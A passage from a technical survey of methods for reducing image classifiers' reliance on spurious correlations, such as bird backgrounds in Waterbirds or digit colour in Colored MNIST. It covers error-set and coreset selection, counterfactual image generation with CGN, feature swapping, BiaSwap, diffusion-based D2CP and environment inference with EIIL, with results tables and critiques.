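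| Joint training | The small network takes over the bias and leaves the rest | Two networks of equal size often did worse than ordinary training |
| Few epochs | The network fits the bias before it fits the exceptions | Stopping too early or too late made the error set less informative |

A small network might easily learn a rare but simple cue that a model trained on 2,000 examples could miss, because the cue would hardly appear in the sample.

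Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a mathematical condition for the few-epochs case. They analyse a simplified network with two classes, in which the bias attribute has strength $\beta^s$, the target attribute has strength $\beta^c$, and a share $\alpha$ of the examples is bias-aligned. If

$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

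then for some period at the start of training, bias-aligned examples have an expected loss below $\ln 2$, the loss of a coin flip, and conflicting ones have an expected loss above it. An error set collected during this period would tend to separate the two. With 95% alignment, the bias has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the target attribute. With 60% alignment, it has to be more than five times as strong. This may help explain why LfF, which also relies on early learning, did worse than ordinary training once a tenth or more of the images conflicted with the bias.

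### Mislabelled examples in the error set

Wrong labels harm error sets for much the same reason that they harm LfF. Suppose 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random and the biased model relies entirely on the background. The model then misclassifies about 456 mislabelled images from the two large groups and 216 correctly labelled images whose background conflicts with the label. Two thirds of the error set would be mislabelled images, and the second stage would multiply their influence.

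Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a first-stage loss designed to tolerate wrong labels does not keep mislabelled examples out of the error set, because a model that resists the noise will still disagree with the wrong labels. Keeping only the errors with the highest loss, as one later method does, makes the problem worse.

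Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels first. They replace each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in an existing network's representation. Any two-stage method can then use the corrected labels, and they report improved worst-group accuracy under label noise with two methods that retrain only a network's last layer. The correction works if examples of the same class lie close together in the representation. They assume the network was trained on clean labels, though they cite evidence that representations tend to be robust to label noise. If the representation grouped images by background instead of class, the majority vote could relabel the conflicting examples that the second stage needs.

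### Selecting examples by learning speed or memorisation

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing the right training examples can make ordinary training robust without a special loss. It compared five ways of scoring examples on ten datasets. One score, EL2N, measures the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. Another counts how often the network classifies an example correctly and later misclassifies it. Scores like these, computed from a network's training, generally gave some indication of which examples conflict with the bias, while scores based on distances in a pretrained representation were close to useless on realistic data. But training on a less biased subset did not reliably produce a robust model.

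Fazla and Hashemi argue that a single difficulty score does not distinguish images that are hard because the background is misleading from images that are hard because the bird itself is difficult to recognise. They train two networks. The first gives more weight to examples it already fits well, so that it learns the bias. The second trains in a product of experts with the first. Each example gets two scores, its average loss over the training of each network. Computing these scores takes less computation than measuring how far a network has to memorise the example, which they stand in for.

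The method first selects examples that were hard for the biased network. It fills the rest of the subset with examples that were easy for that network, using their second score to choose a range of difficulties if the subset is small, or only the easiest examples if it is large. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, twice the number of conflicting ones, so even a subset this small can hold all the conflicting images and an equal number of others.

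The table gives worst-group accuracy after ordinary training with balanced classes. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are image sets with the background as the bias attribute.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
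| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| 10% balanced by group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

Selecting the hardest examples by EL2N worked well on Waterbirds but was worse than random selection on the two sets in the right-hand columns. In every case, the two-score method did better than training on all the data. On Waterbirds, it also beat the 86.0% listed for JTT, although that figure comes from earlier work with a different training set-up. Training on the subset takes little compute, but choosing it requires first training two networks on the full dataset.

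Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains the first-stage network to the end, so there is no need to decide when to stop. By then the network fits almost every training example, and its errors are no longer informative. Kumar proposes that the network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule but memorises the conflicting ones individually, and that memorised answers are easier to change. The method therefore blurs each training image and checks whether the prediction changes.

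On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the conflicting images, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Blurring flagged 462 images, of which 36.6% were conflicting. By the counts above, JTT's error set contained only about half of the conflicting images, but a larger share of the set, about 46%, was conflicting. Rebalancing with the images flagged by blurring raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels.

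These results come from a single run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other strengths of blur. Waterbirds also suits this test, because blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the broad colours of land or water. If the bias were a fine texture, blurring would remove the shortcut, and the predictions might well change for the bias-aligned images instead.

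## Generating or recombining training data to break the correlation

Reweighting emphasises bias-conflicting examples, but the training set may have few or none. Three methods from 2021 create such examples. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) generates images that combine the shape of one class with the texture and background of others. Feature swapping and BiaSwap recombine parts of existing training images.

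An ordinary image generator learns to reproduce its training data, including the bias, so it doesn't solve the problem. The Autonomous Vision Group, to which Sauer and Geiger belong, illustrates this in a blog post with a generator trained on coloured digits. It produces red zeros and yellow eights but no blue zeros.

### Structural causal models and counterfactual images

A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable in a system arises from its causes. The equation for variable $S_j$ is

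$$S_j := f_j(PA_j, U_j),$$

where $PA_j$ are the variables that directly cause $S_j$, and $U_j$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The function $f_j$ is called a mechanism. Sauer and Geiger assume independent mechanisms, meaning that replacing one leaves the others as they were. If a cow walks from grass onto sand, for example, the background changes but the cow keeps its shape.

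An intervention replaces a mechanism, for instance by fixing the background to sand, while a counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as how a given photograph would look if the background were sand. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, describe the standard procedure for counterfactuals, which is to infer the noise behind the observed case, make the intervention, and recompute the outcome with the same noise. Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) does not have to infer the noise because it draws the noise itself. It makes variants of its own images rather than editing real photographs.

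For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model has four equations:

$$M := f_{\text{shape}}(Y_1, U_1), \quad F := f_{\text{text}}(Y_2, U_2), \quad B := f_{\text{bg}}(Y_3, U_3), \quad X := C(M, F, B).$$

$M$ is a mask marking the object's outline, $F$ is its texture, $B$ is the background, $X$ is the finished image, and each $Y$ is a class label. All three labels are the same while the generators train. To make a counterfactual image, CGN draws them independently, so in a ten-class dataset the colour matches the digit only 10% of the time, as in an unbiased test set.

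### The composer and the three generators

The composer $C$ is a fixed formula that CGN applies to each pixel:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b.$$

If the mask is 0.9 at a pixel where the foreground brightness is 200 and the background brightness is 50, the composed pixel has a brightness of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. Because the composer has no learned parameters, the generators have to learn to produce separate parts of the image that this formula can combine.

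On ImageNet, each generator starts as a copy of BigGAN, an existing network that generates an ImageNet-style picture for a given class. Another copy of BigGAN, which stays fixed, supplies the pictures to imitate. Four losses then give the generators their separate roles:

- The reconstruction loss compares CGN's image with the one BigGAN produces from the same noise and label. It measures differences in pixels and in the features of VGG16, a pretrained classifier.
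- The shape loss makes the mask clear-cut. U2-Net, a network that finds the most noticeable object in a picture, turns the shape generator's output into a mask. One term is the entropy of each mask value, which is 0 bits at 0 or 1, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 1 bit at 0.5. The other penalises masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the image.
- The texture loss removes the object's outline. CGN cuts 36 small patches from where the mask is highest, arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarges the grid to full size. The loss compares the texture generator's output with this grid, so an elephant gradually becomes a sheet of elephant skin.
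- The background loss is the amount of noticeable object that U2-Net finds in the background generator's output. As it falls, the object shrinks and disappears, and the generator fills the gap.

The training objective is the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}} + 300\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + 500\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 2000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}},$$

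where the first two terms make up the reconstruction loss and the next two the shape loss.

Sauer and Geiger describe class labels as the only supervision apart from their design choices, but those choices include networks trained on other people's annotations. One of these, U2-Net, learned to separate objects from backgrounds using 10,553 images with labelled masks. The system doesn't need background labels for ImageNet photographs, but it still depends on human labels for what counts as an object.

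The version for handwritten digits uses no pretrained networks. The texture generator cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, which destroys any shape. A second texture generator replaces the background generator because a digit's background needs no overall structure.

Sauer and Geiger switched the losses off one at a time to test whether each was necessary. They measured the average mask value and the Inception score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images.

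| Loss switched off | Inception score | Average mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| BigGAN alone | 202.9 | – |

The high scores without the texture or background loss are a sign of failure. At an average mask of 0.9, the texture generator supplies nearly the whole picture and can copy BigGAN, so CGN has separated nothing. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, did not see this collapse when they removed the texture loss. They measured an average mask of 0.4, but their textures still contained pieces of background. The texture loss therefore seems necessary, although the average mask does not reliably show this.

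### From three labels to a trained classifier

One of the paper's examples combines the shape of a triumphal arch, the texture of an Indian elephant and the background of a viaduct. Its path into classifier training is:

1. CGN draws random noise and the three labels.
2. The generators produce a mask in the shape of an arch, a sheet of elephant skin and the surroundings of a viaduct.
3. The composer fills the arch with elephant skin and places it on the background.
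4. A ResNet-50 classifier with three output layers, or heads, receives the image. The correct answer is "triumphal arch" for the shape head, "Indian elephant" for the texture head and "viaduct" for the background head.

Because CGN draws the labels independently, the texture in the generated images provides no information about the shape label. Each training batch is half generated images and half real photographs. On real photographs, the classifier averages the three heads' outputs and learns to predict the ordinary label from the average.

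The final classifier also uses this average, so texture and background still affect its prediction. Training encourages only the individual heads to ignore the other factors, and these heads share all their earlier layers. For digits, Sauer and Geiger use a single classifier that learns only the shape label.

### Results on three sets of digits

In this version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour, with slight random variation. Double-colored MNIST also ties the background colour to the digit. Wildlife MNIST replaces the two colours with striped and veined textures. The test sets randomise colours and textures, and random guessing scores 10%.

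The comparison includes IRM, which looks for relations that stay the same across environments. With two environments, the cues matched the label 90% of the time in one and 100% in the other. With five, the rates were 90%, 92.5%, 95%, 97.5% and 100%. Another earlier method, Learning Not to Learn, trains a network to discard information about a known bias.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife |
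|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8 | 67.7 | 11.3 |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8 | 69.9 | 11.5 |
| Real images plus ordinary generated ones | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Real images plus CGN images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

Ordinary generated images hardly helped, so CGN's gain comes from combinations that never occurred in its training images, not just from more data.

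The comparison with IRM is less informative because IRM's training data included digits with the wrong colour or texture. If the environments were equally large, about 5% of the images conflicted with the bias, whether there were two environments or five. The table has no result for ordinary training on those data. In Nam and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 77.6% with 5% conflicting images, so part of IRM's advantage over the first row may come from its training data.

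CGN needs many generated images because the real ones remain in the training set. With 50,000 fully biased real images and 10,000 counterfactual ones, colour would still match the digit in about 85% of the combined set. With a million counterfactual ones, the share would fall to about 14%. Sauer and Geiger found that accuracy kept rising with the number of counterfactual images, and that it also rose when they made several variants from the same noise.

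### Results on photographs

Cue-conflict images have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A classifier's shape preference is how much it relies on shape rather than texture when classifying these images. The table also includes classifiers trained on stylised images, which are ImageNet photographs with altered textures.

| Training | Shape preference (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
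|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.1 |
| Stylised images only | 81.4 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| CGN, shape head | 54.8 | |
| CGN, texture head | 16.7 | |
| CGN, background head | 22.9 | |
| CGN, average of the heads | | 74.0 |

The CGN heads differ in the intended direction, but the table's 54.8% shape preference is for the shape head alone, while its 74.0% accuracy is for the average of all three heads. A designer who used only the shape head would get the stronger shape preference but lose an unknown amount of accuracy.

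Sauer and Geiger also measured how much classifiers rely on the background, using altered photographs from nine broad classes. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between a test set where each object appears on a background from its own class and one where the background comes from a random class.

| Training | Original photographs (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) |
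|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 94.7 | 85.9 | 78.5 | 7.4 |
| Random backgrounds only | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 0.2 |
| CGN | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |

CGN cut the gap between accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds by 4.0 points, but 2.8 of those points came from lower accuracy on same-class backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. The classifier became less dependent on the background, but only slightly better at recognising objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

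### What CGN assumes

CGN cannot determine from biased data which factor defines the label. The designer chooses shape by training the classifier on the shape labels, and would have to choose colour instead for the tomato-ripeness problem.

Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that assuming a known causal structure is a strong requirement. They reply that writing one down can be a principled way to give a system human knowledge, and they suggest that future methods could discover the mechanisms automatically.

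In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger partly relax the assumption by using environments. They trained three classifiers on CGN's double-coloured digits, one for each factor, and tested them in environments where the cues matched the label 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background-colour classifier's rose from 82.5% to 90.2% and the object-colour classifier's from 58.7% to 65.1%, so only shape had a stable relation to the label. This method identifies the right factor from a given list, but it requires the environment labels that CGN otherwise avoids. The object-colour result also suggests that the generated colours were imperfect, since a good colour classifier should almost always be right when colour always matches the digit.

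The composer also relies on the assumption that an image has one main object in front of a background. Sauer and Geiger accept that this assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for many medical images. They suggest that other kinds of image may need different but equally strong assumptions.

Even suitable photographs lose realism, as shown by the drop in Inception score from 202.9 to 130.2. Textures for small objects can include sky, and parts of a removed object can remain in the background. Sauer and Geiger suggest adjusting the patch size to the object and adding a small network after the composer to refine the picture. They consider leftover parts harmless because a new object will cover them, which is true only if the new object is large enough and in the right place. They also note that even generators better than theirs could not yet produce data good enough to train a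 competitive ImageNet classifier.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that CGN's three fixed mechanisms do not suit datasets with other or unknown factors, and that using a separate generator for each factor takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, CONIC, learns to change one attribute of an image at a time while keeping the others. It works with any number of attributes, but it needs their values for the training images, which is the kind of annotation that debiasing methods are meant to avoid.

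They also measure how much correlation remains to be removed. In their causal model, hidden common causes link two attributes $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, and the strength of this confounding is twice the attributes' mutual information, $2I(Z_i; Z_j)$. For ten digits and ten colours at 99% alignment, the mutual information is about 3.2 bits. Doubling the dataset by adding randomly coloured digits lowers it to about 0.9 bits, so a substantial part of the correlation remains.

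For the cost of the generators, Ambekar, in *SKDCGN*, proposes training a small network to imitate each of CGN's three BigGAN-based ones.

### Two reproductions

Bagad and colleagues tested the digit results with generators that Sauer and Geiger had released, as did Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Ankit and colleagues also trained new generators from scratch with the supplied settings. All the classifiers in the table trained on both real and counterfactual images.

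| Test accuracy (%) | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Bagad and colleagues, released generator | 95.9 | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| Ankit and colleagues, released generator | 97.0 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| Ankit and colleagues, new generator | 69.0 | 88.5 | 72.9 |

The released generators reproduce most of the original gains, but training new ones is less reliable. Bagad and colleagues found that some digit masks collapsed into a dark circle with a white border, after which training no longer improved them. They added a penalty for mask pixels near the edge of the image, which digits rarely reach, and then averaged 89.8% on Colored MNIST.

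On Wildlife MNIST, the two teams' scores with released generators differ by more than 25 points. The original paper describes training on both real and counterfactual images, but Bagad and colleagues found that the released code used only counterfactual ones. When they also left out the real images, their accuracy rose from 62.8% to 81.4%. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because they ran most experiments only once.

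Neither team could train a classifier on all of ImageNet, so both used a subset with about 35,000 training images, which makes their results weaker evidence about the original claims. Bagad and colleagues measured shape preferences of 49.1% for the shape head and 20.5% for the texture head, similar to the original pattern. Their background gap was 4.9 points. But their CGN classifier did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on three robustness tests. On sketches, for example, it scored 11.8% against 24.1%. The ResNet-50 had not been fine-tuned on the small subset, so that extra training may have caused part of the CGN classifier's lower scores.

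Ankit and colleagues got a much worse result on the subset, with 11.4% test accuracy using CGN images and 73.1% without them. Something else probably went wrong, because their ordinary classifier scored only 17.3% on the nine-class photographs, where Sauer and Geiger's scored 95.6%. They blame the small training set, but Bagad and colleagues scored 86.8% on those photographs with CGN, using a subset of the same size.

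Training also took longer than the paper's figure of 12 hours on one graphics card. Bagad and colleagues estimated more than 200 hours with the default settings, then found another settings file in the released materials that cut the time to about 20 hours. They asked Sauer and Geiger for the classifier weights and missing details, but received a late reply that answered only some of their questions.

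### Swapping features between images

Feature swapping does not require naming a causal structure or generating realistic images. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tested why reweighting has limits. They varied the number of different conflicting images available and how often the network saw them, using training batches of 256 images.

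| Conflicting images in the dataset (%) | Conflicting images in each batch (%) | Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 83.8 | 47.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 78.0 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 67.2 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Training worked better with a varied set of bias-conflicting images that was shown rarely than with a small set that was shown often. A network can memorise a small set without learning all the ways people write a digit. Bias-aligned images vary widely in handwriting, so Lee and colleagues try to separate the handwriting from the colour and reuse it.

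Their method trains two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. One encoder should capture the target attribute as $z_i$ and the other the bias as $z_b$. Two linear classifiers, $C_i$ and $C_b$, each receive both lists, joined as $z = [z_i; z_b]$. As in LfF, the bias classifier trains with generalised cross-entropy and the target classifier with cross-entropy weighted by relative difficulty:

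$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_i(z), y) + \lambda_{\text{dis}}\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z), y).$$

Each loss updates only its own encoder, although both classifiers receive all the features.

After some training, the method shuffles the bias features within each batch, so that each $z_i$ gets the bias features $\tilde{z}_b$ and bias label $\tilde{y}$ of another image. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_i([z_i; \tilde{z}_b]), y) + \lambda_{\text{swap}_b}\,\text{GCE}(C_b([z_i; \tilde{z}_b]), \tilde{y}).$$

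Suppose the batch contains a green 3 and a red 7. The method can combine the shape features of the 3 with the colour features of the 7. The target classifier must then predict "3" and the bias classifier "7". In a batch of 256 images where 99% follow the bias, only two or three real images conflict with it, but about 230 of the shuffled pairs would.

The weight $W(z)$ is still larger for images that were hard before the shuffle. With the weights from the earlier LfF example, 0.09 for aligned images and 0.71 for conflicting ones, aligned images would make up about 93% of the total weight if 99% of the images were aligned. Their varied handwriting can therefore contribute to training even though each aligned image has a small weight.

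Swapping features works only if the encoders have separated shape from colour. If the bias encoder also captures the shape of the 7, the combined features contain evidence for both digits but are labelled 3. If the target encoder captures the green of the 3, swapping leaves that part of the bias in place. Lee and colleagues found that swapping from the start of training did not help, because the features were still too mixed.

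They report higher accuracy than LfF on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and the BFFHQ faces. On Colored MNIST, however, ReBias was more accurate than their method at every level of bias they tested. With 0.5% conflicting images, for example, ReBias reached 70.5% and their method 65.2%. They tested only conflicting faces for BFFHQ, because a classifier that relied entirely on gender would correctly classify the aligned half of an unbiased test set. All three datasets contain some conflicting images, unlike the digits on which Sauer and Geiger tested CGN.

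### BiaSwap

BiaSwap produces new images. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, first train a biased classifier with the same loss as LfF's, then score each training image:

$$\text{score}(x) = \left| \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y] - \max_k p_k(x) \right|.$$

The first term is 1 if the classifier's answer $\hat{y}$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\max_k p_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence. A correct answer with 95% confidence scores 0.05, a correct answer with 40% confidence scores 0.60, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 0.90. The method treats images with above-average scores as bias-conflicting, so it needs no bias labels.

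The average score is a convenient threshold, but it can be very low. If aligned images average 0.001 and the 1% of images that are conflicting average 0.90, the threshold is about 0.01. The method would then put an aligned image in the conflicting group even if the classifier labeled it correctly with 98% confidence. Another problem is that a low-confidence error scores lower than a confident one, though it may also come from a conflicting image. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold worked reasonably well on their datasets.

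To make new images, they adapt a swapping autoencoder, an existing network that divides an image into content and style. Its encoder turns image $x^1$ into codes $z_c^1$ and $z_s^1$, and its generator can combine the content of one image with the style of another:

$$x_{\text{new}} = G(z_c^1, z_s^2).$$

The network learns to reconstruct ordinary images from their own codes. Training against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, makes the results more realistic. Another discriminator compares small patches of $x_{\text{new}}$ with patches of $x^2$, so that the new image acquires the second image's style.

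An unmodified swapping autoencoder takes these patches from anywhere in the image and may transfer irrelevant details. BiaSwap chooses places that matter to the biased classifier. A class activation map gives the importance of each location $(u, v)$ for class $c$:

$$I_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(u,v), \qquad P(u,v) = \frac{e^{I_c(u,v)}}{\sum_{u',v'} e^{I_c(u',v')}}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the classifier's $k$-th feature map, $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $P$ is the chance of choosing a patch. A location with importance 3 is about 20 times as likely to supply a patch as one with importance 0. If the classifier recognises boats by the water, most patches should come from the water.

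The final step generates images by combining the content of aligned images with the style of conflicting ones. For example, the shape of a red 0 and the colour of a blue digit give a blue 0. Kim and colleagues then train a new classifier on the original and generated images together. They report better results than earlier methods on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, BAR and BFFHQ. They also aimed to keep accuracy high on aligned images, where they found that methods such as LfF lose a lot of accuracy.

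An activation map shows which parts of an image influence the classifier's prediction, but not which features in those parts matter. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so BiaSwap relies on the autoencoder to treat colour as style and shape as content. This division suits biases in colour, texture or weather effects, but is less suited to biases in the shape or arrangement of objects, which the autoencoder would tend to preserve as content.

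Both methods also rely on LfF's assumption that the bias is easier to learn than the target. If a biased model learned digit shape first, feature swapping would move shapes between images and keep their colours, and BiaSwap would choose its conflicting images by the wrong attribute. CGN avoids this mistake because the designer names the factors in advance.

### Diffusion-based methods

Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can now produce much more realistic images than the generators of 2021, but using them still requires knowing what to change. Komanduri and colleagues survey methods for generating counterfactual images, including diffusion-based ones, and note that most assume labels are available for the causal variables.

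Two recent debiasing methods use diffusion models to find the bias, whereas CGN generates counterexamples to it. *Diffusing DeBias*, the 2025 method described earlier, generates more images with the bias and trains a biased model on them.

D2CP, the method in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), uses a diffusion model to break each image into concepts. An encoder turns the image into several lists of numbers, called concept tokens, and the diffusion model learns to reconstruct the image from them. Ideally, each token captures one visual property. Replacing one selected token in a CelebA face with the corresponding token from another face changed the apparent gender but left most other details the same.

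To decide which concepts represent the bias, D2CP trains a simple linear classifier on the tokens and keeps the images that it classifies most confidently. For class $c$ and concept $k$, the score is

$$r_{c,k} = \left| \langle \bar{E}_{c,k}, \Delta W_k \rangle \right|,$$

where $\bar{E}_{c,k}$ is the concept's average value among those images and $\Delta W_k$ is the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes. Concepts with high scores in both classes count as spurious. D2CP uses them to give every training image an estimated bias label.

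It then trains two branches on top of a fixed, pretrained image network, one to predict the class and one to predict the estimated bias label. Each branch removes from its features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses. If $h$ is the class branch's feature vector and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the bias classifier's directions, the class branch keeps

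$$\tilde{h} = (I - QQ^\top)h.$$

If the features are (3, 4) and the bias classifier uses only the second direction, the class branch would keep (3, 0). Both branches train with Group DRO on groups formed from the estimated labels. XRM, a separate method for inferring groups, provides extra groups.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
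| Ordinary training | 75.0 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 9.4 |
| Concept labels only | 85.6 | 84.4 | 75.9 | 87.2 |
| XRM groups only | 86.3 | 84.6 | 74.9 | 91.0 |
| Both | 86.9 | 88.9 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Full D2CP | 90.8 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 |

Alone, the diffusion-based labels do no better than XRM on three of the four datasets, but combining the two works better than either one. The full method scores highest in the paper among methods that train without group labels. But most of the other methods' scores come from earlier papers, so differences in networks and training may account for some of its lead. D2CP does use group labels on a validation set to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

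The estimated labels varied in accuracy. On CelebA's training set, they matched the true gender for 98.7% of images in one group but only 50.3% in another, which is about chance. To measure the effect of these errors, Zhao and colleagues trained the two branches without XRM and compared different labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with random labels, 83.3% with concept labels and 90.4% with true labels.

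A high concept score shows only that a concept helps the linear classifier separate the classes, which the target attribute should also do. In World B, where colour is both the target and the most predictive cue, D2CP could give colour the highest score and train the class branch to discard it.

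## Inferring the missing groups or environments

D2CP estimates a bias label for every image and then trains with Group DRO, which needs such labels. Two earlier methods used the same strategy. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), from Creager and colleagues (2021), sorts the training examples into two environments. GEORGE, from Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues' *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), divides each class into clusters. IRM or Group DRO then uses the inferred labels in place of recorded ones. Both methods need an assumption about how the bias appears in the data, because pooled data alone are not enough to identify which feature is stable.

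### EIIL: the split that most violates invariance

EIIL starts with a reference classifier, usually a network trained with ERM, and keeps it fixed. For each training example $i$, it learns $q_i(e)$, the probability that the example belongs to environment $e$. The loss in that environment is

$$\tilde{R}^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i),$$

and EIIL adjusts the probabilities to make the gradient from IRMv1, $\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \tilde{R}^e(w \cdot \Phi, q) \|$, as large as possible. IRM shrinks this gradient by changing the model while the environments stay fixed. EIIL enlarges it by changing the environments while the model stays fixed. It then assigns each example to one environment and trains a new model from scratch with IRM or Group DRO.

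Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers the ideal case, in which the reference model uses only the spurious feature. Splitting the examples by whether this feature agrees with the label then violates the invariance constraint as much as possible. Conversely, if environments differ in how often the feature agrees with the label, a reference model that uses only this feature violates the constraint the most.

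Eight Waterbirds images illustrate this, with a reference model that uses only the background:

| Images | Bird | Background | Reference prediction | Inferred environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Landbird | Land | Landbird | 1 |
| 4–6 | Waterbird | Water | Waterbird | 1 |
| 7 | Landbird | Water | Waterbird | 2 |
| 8 | Waterbird | Land | Landbird | 2 |

The reference model gives the same output for all four images with a water background. The three in environment 1 all show waterbirds, and the one in environment 2 shows a landbird. Among these images, the share of waterbirds is therefore 100% in environment 1 and 0% in environment 2, the largest possible difference. Moving image 6 to environment 2 would halve this difference. In the next stage, a classifier that relies on the background is wrong on every image in environment 2, while one that recognises the birds is right in both environments.

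The constraint alone does not single out this split. Sorting the eight images by type of bird also gives shares of 100% and 0% for each background, but it does not show that the background is misleading. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several splits can be equally good by this criterion. In this example, the gradient differs between the two splits. If the reference model gives a probability of 75% to the bird that matches the background, the gradient is 0.21 in size in each environment under the split in the table, and zero under the split by type of bird.

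### What EIIL achieved

The last column of the table shows IRM with the original environments for Colored MNIST and Group DRO with group information for the other two datasets.

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | EIIL | Method given the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

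EIIL beat IRM on Colored MNIST because the environments it infers differ more than the original ones. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one original environment and 90% in the other, whereas in EIIL's ideal split the figures are 0% and 100%. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, accuracy was almost the same, at 68.0%, so the ERM model had evidently learned to rely on colour.

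On Waterbirds, most of the bias-conflicting images ended up in the same environment when the reference model was trained for only one epoch. Reference models trained for longer worked less well. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network relies most on the background early in training, and JTT's error set is based on the same assumption.

EIIL's gain of 5.4 points on CivilComments is little evidence that it can discover groups, because the gain came from balancing the classes, not from finding comments that mention particular identities. Creager and colleagues tuned the reference model along with everything else, and the best one gave the same answer for every comment. It misclassified all the comments of one class, so the two environments were the toxic and non-toxic comments.

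Part of EIIL's benefit can come from reweighting. Creager and colleagues tested this on census data in which race and sex predicted income in the training set, but the relationship reversed in the test set. EIIL with IRM scored 79.8%, and still scored 69.2% without the invariance penalty. This is because IRM gives both environments equal total weight, so each example in the smaller one counts more. With random environments, IRM scored only 17.6%.

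### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL failed on Colored MNIST when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In that case the reference model relied on shape, so the inferred environments made shape look unstable and colour look reliable.

Creager and colleagues also tested higher noise levels. With 10% to 20% of labels wrong, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and above 20% it matched or beat IRM. With the hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level. This confirms that the reference model caused the failure, but building a classifier like this requires knowing the bias.

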